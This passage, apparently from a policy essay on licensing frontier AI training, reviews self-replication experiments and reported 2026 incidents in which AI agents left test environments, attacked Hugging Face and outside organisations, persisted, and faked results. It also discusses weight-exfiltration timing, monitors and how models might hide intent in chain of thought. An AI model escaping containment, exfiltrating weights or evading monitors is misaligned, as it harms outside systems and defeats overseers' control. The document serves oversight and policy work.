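| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
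| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 was far better at the steps after the break-in, an improvement that a test of hacking alone would not have shown.

The percentages leave out runs that the model refused, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs. With those runs included, it produced a working copy in about 15% of runs. Rewording the task could overcome the Qwen models' refusals.

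In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more servers in 2 hours and 41 minutes, leaving it running on four machines across three continents. Each copy attacked the next server without human intervention. This was a single successful chain. In more systematic trials with Qwen3.5-122B, success rates were low, at 9% for the second server and 6% for the third.

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts in a day if failed attempts took no longer, but finding 17 suitable targets is the obstacle.

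Air and colleagues think this is probably the main barrier outside the laboratory. Few servers on the internet have the right chips, and fewer still are easy to break into. The test servers each had one simple flaw and no further defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find them. The results therefore show that models can complete the sequence when every part of it is easy, but not that a frontier model could get its own weights out of a guarded data centre, since no closed model attempted that.

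Smaller models that run on cheap devices would have more machines to copy themselves to. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments with poorly secured household gadgets, such as internet-connected ovens and Android TV boxes. According to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*, the researchers ran a model across 15 inexpensive TV boxes, and another small model set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence once the researchers had removed some of the security steps, but they needed separate computing infrastructure.

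Anthropic estimated that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It called this a rough projection. Two of its researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Company rules have moved in the opposite direction from these results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, originally required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues report that a 2024 version reduced this to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release. A regulator that wanted a replication test to have consequences would have to mandate them.

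### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not intend to release. It ran tens of thousands of agents on difficult cyber tasks in a closed environment with reduced safeguards. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that around 1,200 of the agents found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

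According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the public internet and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on outside servers, stored material in another organisation's account and set up ways to keep their access. Axios reports that one agent, running low on its computing budget, handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The project thus outlasted the agent that started it, though no model copied itself.

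The agents had therefore left their environment, obtained outside computers and shown some persistence. But by OpenAI's account, the attack did not involve copying the models' weights or running a model elsewhere. The models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down. It began to do so on 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' propensity to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This propensity is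 hard to certify in advance because it can vary so much with the setting.

Some of this behaviour had begun in training. In May, agents in training runs left one another messages in a shared internal service, and by the end of the month agents had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. A licence that addressed escape only after training would not have covered these early signs.

In the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and that they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anadolu Agency reported that the models breached three organisations and that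 malicious software written by one model ran on 15 systems. The model itself did not spread to those systems.

Air and colleagues mention another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox by finding and exploiting real flaws. It did not transfer its weights or replicate either.

| Event | Left its assigned environment | Copied weights | Obtained outside computers | Ran a copy of the model | Persisted |
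|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview leaves a sandbox | Yes | No | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | None reported | Yes | None reported | For days, while OpenAI still ran the models |
| Anthropic models breach outside organisations | Yes, through an open connection | None reported | Yes | None reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's test | Yes, under instructions | Yes | Yes, from a prepared set | Yes | Not tested against defenders |

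METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. These incidents include much more than escape, but they suggest that the July attack was not an isolated failure.

### Wording for a licence

The phrase "escape as a computer worm" doesn't describe any of these incidents well. Taken literally, it would cover a model that copied itself from machine to machine, which has happened only in experiments, so a developer could have complied with the clause and still let its agents break into Hugging Face.

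A better clause would list the steps and make each one a breach if the developer had not authorised it. During training, testing and internal use, the developer would have to prevent a model from acting on systems outside an approved list, sending its weights anywhere, starting copies of itself, keeping access after an order to stop, or obtaining computers, accounts or money. The July attack would have breached this clause as soon as an agent reached the internet. The clause should apply regardless of the model's reasons. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its agents were only trying to finish a test or believed their targets were simulated.

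The clause should also cover successors that a model trains. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores whether a model can write the code and training data for an offspring that can do the same. The offspring learns its own weights, so a ban on copying weights would not apply to it. The paper starts with offspring that can only repeat this loop, and training a capable successor would take far more data and computation. A licence could cover both copies and successors by forbidding a model to train or start any other model without authorisation.

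Forbidding the ability to replicate would be as impractical as forbidding cyber skill, and a model with 27 billion parameters can already replicate under easy conditions. The licence could instead require stricter containment for models that are better at replicating. Developers would test checkpoints on each step of replication and on the whole sequence, using a stand-in file as large as the model's real weights. They would report the number of attempts, the refusals and the defences in place. They would also have to report every unprompted attempt to replicate, including those that failed at the first step, because these would be the most direct evidence that a model is inclined to replicate.

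## Containing a model while it is being trained

By the time a developer seeks release approval, its model may have spent weeks running commands on the developer's computers. In pre-training, a model only predicts text, and no machine acts on its predictions. But during reinforcement learning, developers now let the unfinished model use tools. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and tries again. The training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, which can include breaking a rule that the scoring program did not check.

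A model could damage outside systems or copy itself out during training, well before any official considers its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts frontier reinforcement learning among the company's riskiest work, because it can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Tests designed for release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access to the model.

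Current law does little about the training period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, covers models it has released externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

A training licence could require the developer to protect the weights from the first step of the run, since a model can be stolen before it has ever used a tool. The developer would have to meet the full containment conditions before first giving the model tools, and an official could withhold permission for training with tools until the developer had tested the pre-trained model.

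### Isolating the network and slowing outgoing data

Network isolation means that a model in training cannot connect to the internet or to the developer's other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the model's work from the underlying computer, and network controls that cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. OpenAI now considers this the responsible way to train frontier models.

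Isolation makes some training less realistic. For example, a model learning to do research online would have to practise on stored copies of web pages. A licence could also require that no single failure opens a route to the internet, which is OpenAI's stated aim.

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights if isolation fails. The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the permitted speed. Sending two terabytes of weights at one megabyte a second would take 2 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At one gigabit a second, it would take less than four and a half hours.

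A frontier run can last for months, so even the slow transfer could finish if nobody noticed it. The limit is useful mainly because it gives people time to respond. An alarm set to go off after 1% of the weights had left would sound within six hours. Smaller models get less protection. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's replication tests would take about 33 hours to transfer, and storing each weight with fewer bits would shorten the time for any model.

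Developers can set a much lower limit on outgoing data during training than after release, because a training cluster has no customers to serve. At ten kilobytes a second, sending out two terabytes would take more than six years. The limit has to apply to all outgoing connections together, or a model could split the transfer between them. It does almost nothing to protect other people's computers, because a worm as small as Slammer would still get through at once and an agent can attack a server with short commands. Developers have to prevent those attacks through isolation.

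### Security levels for the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably defeat. Jeff Alstott, who had asked the Senate for assessments during training, co-wrote the study.

| Level | Attackers that the security should probably defeat |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
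| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Developers would reach the higher levels by combining many measures, such as keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access, and encrypting the weights even while the chips are using them. According to the study, companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

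With these levels, a licence could set a more definite requirement than the "adequate" cybersecurity in the 2023 memo. A regulator could require SL3 for one class of run and SL4 for a more dangerous one. The level would have to match the model expected at the end of the run, because a company can't rebuild a data centre within a week of finding that a checkpoint is dangerous.

RAND designed the levels for human attackers. A model in training resembles an insider because it already runs on the developer's chips, and it may be skilled at hacking, with thousands of copies working at once. SL3, the first level that covers insiders, therefore seems the lowest that could be adequate. Even SL5 would not be enough alone, because a model can attack other organisations without moving its weights.

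### Watching what the model does

Action monitoring is meant to catch a model that has found a gap in the barriers. In OpenAI's system, as described in August 2026, small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

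OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule is sensible because it makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain.

A slow connection makes a delayed human response much less dangerous. If people take an hour to respond, a model sending data at one megabyte a second could send out 3.6 gigabytes, less than 0.2% of a two-terabyte file. At one gigabit a second, it could send 450 gigabytes, nearly a quarter of the file.

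OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds about 20% to the computation spent on running them. A company that skipped monitoring would have a cost advantage, which is one reason to impose the condition on every developer.

Monitoring also depends on how openly a model reasons. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can easily catch a model that writes that it intends to cheat. But if the developer trains the model to avoid such statements, the model may learn to cheat without writing them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the former OpenAI researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention a drop in the monitorability of the company's Astra-class models. One of the three had worked to identify the cause of the drop. A licence could require developers to measure monitorability at each checkpoint, and could restrict training that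 rewards or penalises the chain of thought.

### Checkpoint tests, stopping rules and shutdown

A regulator has to decide how often developers must test a model during the run. An early version of OpenAI's framework called for tests at least every time effective training computation doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective computation accounts for better methods as well as more operations.

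Tests at each doubling become further apart as a run continues. If the 35-day run in the earlier example progressed at a steady rate, its last four tests would fall at about days 4, 9, 17 and 35. The model would go untested during the second half of the run, when it is most capable, until the final day. A licence should therefore set a maximum number of days between tests. It should also require a test before the model gets a new kind of tool, because reinforcement learning can improve a narrow skill with little computation.

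Testing a model during training is useful only if a bad result leads to action. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three company policies, all of which set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. That wording leaves the developer to decide when it must stop. A stricter rule would list the events that require a halt, such as a connection to an unapproved system, an unexplained copy of the weights, or a failure of the monitors. It would also specify who can authorise a restart.

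OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold. At the lower High threshold, it requires them only before deployment. The thresholds cover biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Replication is only a research category, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts nuclear risks in that category too. A licence that covers escape and nuclear weapons would therefore need some stopping rules from elsewhere.

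A stopping rule also needs a shutdown system that works. The controls should be on a system the model cannot reach. Shutting down means ending the training jobs, cancelling the passwords and digital keys available to them, and checking that nothing is still running. An official could require an unannounced drill before the run and time it from the first alarm to the end of the last process. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI began stopping its agents on 20 July 2026, it shut down the service that ran software for its training environments.

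Regular checkpoints make stopping a run cheaper because the developer can resume from the latest saved copy, but idle chips are still expensive. If renting each of 100,000 chips costs $2 an hour, a full stop costs $4.8 million a day, minus whatever the company can recover by using the chips for other work. That expense could discourage staff from stopping a run on weak evidence, which is a good reason to set the rules for stopping before the run begins.

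### Training a model to be less inclined to escape

Containment limits what a model can do if it tries to escape. Some researchers also want to make models less likely to try, by changing their pre-training data. Public text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or resist control, and a model trained on this text might learn to behave like those systems.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea by pre-training language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They varied how much text the models saw about AI behaving well or badly, adding artificial documents to some training sets. They then described situations to each model and recorded how often it preferred a misaligned action, one that conflicts with what its developers or users want.

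Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

A fall of four fifths is large, and the method suits a licence because a developer can submit the extra documents for review before the run. It also complements filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to work better on facts than on tendencies. But the models were far below frontier scale, and it is much easier to measure how a model answers a question about a described situation than how an agent behaves after hours of failure on a real task. Long reinforcement learning could also teach a model that breaking rules earns a high score. Even if the result carried over fully, a 9% rate would mean roughly one bad choice in eleven, and training runs may involve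 tens of thousands of agents. The method could reduce the number of attempts that containment has to stop, but an official should not accept weaker containment in return.

### How developers halted training in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

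On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring. Preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold contributed to the decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

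OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards, then restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. A licence might work in much the same way, since the company had to gather evidence at a small scale before proceeding at a larger one.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

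OpenAI's next pause, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, began on 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents test its barriers, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training now takes place without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production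 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

These halts make it hard to argue that a frontier run cannot be stopped once it has started. But the pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI chose when each one began, what it covered and what evidence was enough to end it. It announced the October restart on the 23rd, more than three weeks after training had resumed. Under a licence, a regulator could have required the evidence before training resumed.

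### What a safety case has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training as part of development.

The argument begins with a precise claim, such as that no model in a given run will act on a computer outside an approved list. Supporting claims might be that the network has no route to other computers, that the monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, for example the results of attempts to break the barriers or the time taken to shut down a run in a drill. A reader who doubts the conclusion can see which claim or piece of evidence to challenge.

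The argument also has to show how far the safeguards depend on one another. Suppose that a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in 100 serious attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same software flaw disables both, the rate could be as high as once in 100. Counting safeguards without examining shared weaknesses can therefore make a run look 100 times safer than it is.

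OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Its guidelines were still provisional.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜's Chinese summary of the post, sets out what the documentation should cover. On alignment, the training team reviews its data and scoring programs, repairs exercises that reward cheating, and checks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. On containment, the team strengthens the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, tests both continuously, and keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. On monitoring, the team has to show that its monitoring system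 catches known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a deadline, the run pauses automatically.

Someone outside the training team then writes a dissent report, setting out weaknesses in the argument and a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must be ready to pause every affected run if a problem such as a newly discovered software flaw undermines the argument.

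### A licence that a company issues to itself

OpenAI's procedure resembles a training licence in that the team has to make a case, and the leaders can refuse approval or withdraw it after the run has started. A legislator could copy the automatic pause and the dissent report, which are both more specific than anything in the 2023 memo.

But the people who decide work for OpenAI, which would be the license applicant. OpenAI can change the procedure, and the guidelines create no legal penalty for ignoring it. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to the pre-training before it, so they don't control what a model learns about weapons during pre-training. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's decisions, but it is itself part of OpenAI's governance. OpenAI's rivals don't have to follow the same rules.

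*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Its definition of a safety case requires the argument to be defensible as well as structured. A long file of test results can be structured without being defensible, and so can a list of every safeguard that never explains why they are enough for the particular model and run. OpenAI's guidelines describe the subjects to cover and the people who must approve, but do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

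Older industries have produced weak safety cases too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a type with decades of service was already safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by deciding to continue training and then collecting evidence to support that decision.

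Sean Heelan, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI assumes that reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should first guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. Zvi would accept some expected interference if the company could and did pay for the damage, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. A licence would have to settle this disagreement by stating which harms a developer may risk and which it must rule out.

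Zvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted more people, including board members and technical staff, to have a veto. He also wanted a blocked or abandoned attempt to count as an incident. Without such a rule, a developer could conclude that a model is harmless when it is only well contained.

Commercial pressure makes internal approval less reliable. Before the July attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible to keep releases on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it took security reports seriously but needed to move faster on security.

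The dissent report depends on employees feeling free to criticise a run. Shortly after publishing its guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but either way, an employee writing a dissent report risks more than a government reviewer whose salary does not depend on the company.

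OpenAI has since called for rules that would also bind its competitors, arguing that a developer holding back alone can fall behind its rivals. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed each of a series of shared limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wanted the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify the limit or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

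## How well dangerous abilities can be predicted before training ends

An official deciding whether to license a training run wants to know whether the finished model will help someone build a weapon or copy itself out of the developer's control. Developers can accurately forecast how well the model will predict ordinary text, which is a much narrower question. How much a licence can settle in advance depends on whether anyone can use that forecast to predict dangerous abilities.

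### What a scaling law predicts

Developers call a model's average error on text its loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a widely used version to more than 400 models:

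L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the next word of a text is never certain. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. Developers train many small models to find the constants A, B, E, α and β. If α were 1/3, for example, a model with eight times as many parameters would have half as much error from limited size, while the other two terms would stay the same.

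OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the computation used for GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results. A newer formula, in *Skaling* (2026), predicted the loss of 112 high-computation runs from runs that used less computation, with an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the error from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

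But an accurate forecast of the loss can miss a large gain in a dangerous subject, because the loss is an average over all the text and dangerous subjects make up very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns virology, and a model halves its loss on those tokens. If virology is about as hard to predict as other text, the overall loss falls by only 0.005%, which is less than a hundredth of the error in the best forecasts.

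### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper gives dozens of examples. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

Experts can misjudge why a model lacks an ability. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or training method and suggested trying a different kind of model. A later model, PaLM, succeeded without such a change, after far more training. A licence applicant could likewise give a plausible but wrong explanation of why its next model will lack a dangerous ability.

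*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^20.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
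| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

A model that improves steadily at each step of a task can appear to gain the whole ability suddenly if the test gives no partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models rose smoothly with size. They also asked more questions and found that the smaller models sometimes succeeded. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will probably fail every time in 50 attempts at a 20-step task.

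For a weapons test, all-or-nothing scoring may be the right measure of danger, since someone who completes 19 of 20 steps might have nothing that works. But developers should also measure the separate steps, because these show progress much earlier. Small errors in forecasting the steps can cause large errors in forecasting the whole task. If a developer predicts 96% reliability per step and the model reaches 98%, it will complete all 20 steps 67% of the time instead of the expected 44%. These percentages assume that the steps are independent, but in practice an agent may notice a mistake and try again, or one misunderstanding may spoil several steps.

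Better scoring does not remove all the uncertainty. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues found that on six tasks the loss improved in small models before the usual scores did, but they could not use this to predict how large a model had to be for those scores to rise.

Chance also affects how an ability appears to change with model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained in the same way from different random starting points. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one good at adding longer numbers and the other bad at it. A developer that trains one model of each size might therefore see a jump or a smooth trend by chance, and few developers could afford to repeat a frontier run to check.

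### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many tests of dangerous knowledge, including WMDP, use multiple-choice questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models to find out why scores on such questions are hard to predict. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, out of all the text it could have written. On a science test, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

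To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a developer has to predict how much probability the model will give each wrong answer, as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small model did.

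*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on many tasks and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance reliably as a challenge.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) discusses the more encouraging result that a model's loss corresponds closely to its abilities as long as the pre-training data stay the same. A licence that requires data filtering would change those data, so a developer could not simply extrapolate from its earlier models, which were trained on unfiltered data. It would have to train a series of small models on the filtered data and extrapolate from those.

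Some forecasts of task performance have succeeded. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on part of a programming test from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the computation, and recorded its predictions before training ended. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method only works on problems that every smaller model can solve at least once in many attempts. The method can therefore predict how fast a weak ability will grow, but not when an ability that the smaller models lack will appear. OpenAI planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large runs began, and hoped that other developers would do the same. A licence could require such predictions, so that officials could compare them with the results.

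### Forecasts from models that already exist

A developer can also learn from other companies' models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the test scores of 77 models from 21 families. One number, roughly a general ability score, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

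Ruan and colleagues used 47 weaker models to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. They could often forecast when a model would begin to do well on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, even from models barely better than guessing. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's score on tests of AI agents, and found that programming skill was especially important. They published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them successfully against new models.

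A regulator could use this method for secret tests, since Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough. Government weapons experts could give a classified test to a dozen existing models, relate the results to the models' public scores, and estimate how the planned model would do. The estimate would be less certain if the planned model were far more capable than all the others.

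Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured the size of prediction errors in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. From a set of 38 models, they repeatedly used the older ones to predict the scores of newer frontier models.

| Starting information | Typical error when predicting the score directly | Typical error when predicting general ability first |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 percentage points | 10.5 |
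| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts were based on a model's release date, probably because later models use better training methods as well as more computation. Their advantage could be partly luck, since there are so few frontier models. Even so, an official should not rely only on the planned amount of computation, which decides whether a run needs a licence. The applicant's own earlier models would be a better guide, because they were trained with many of the same methods.

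Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that leading agents would score between 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, by January 2026. By April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on almost all existing cyber benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the company's safety report. The forecast was therefore probably too low, as Pimpale and colleagues had warned it might be, because they did not account for models using more computation to answer each question.

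Mythos Preview would also have been hard to assess from its training plan. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its cyber skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic nonetheless described a "striking leap" over its previous model on many tests. The AI Security Institute noted that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. An official checking the planned exercises for attack training might have found nothing to object to, and a forecast of the model's programming skill would have been a better warning.

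For biological weapons, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes the most direct method, the formula U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + …, in which U is uplift, each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is that score's weight. Researchers would find the weights from trials with people, then use the formula to estimate uplift for new models without repeating the trials. This would save months, but nobody has shown that it works. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not establish whether AI helped or hindered them, so researchers would need many larger trials to fit the formula.

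*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how models' scores change as they receive more hints. A model that always fails a difficult cyber task alone might succeed with some help, so hints could make the task informative earlier. The paper tested five model families, but only one was a series built for this purpose, with every model trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the forecasting error comes from the method.

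### Estimating rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to each request, a test with 900 requests has only a 9% chance of finding one. At that rate, 90,000 requests from customers would almost certainly produce at least one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of rare harmful answers from a small test. For each request, they measured the probability *p* of a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending that line gives an estimate of the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single request in a much larger set.

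Researchers tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful but rough, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

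The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, which would not be true of an attacker who learns from each refusal. The method needs a model to test, so it can predict what a checkpoint or finished model will do at a larger scale of use, but not what a larger model will do. Finding examples of rare behaviour is still difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method for producing such examples did better than collecting real ones and fine-tuning the model on them.

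### Testing a model partway through the run

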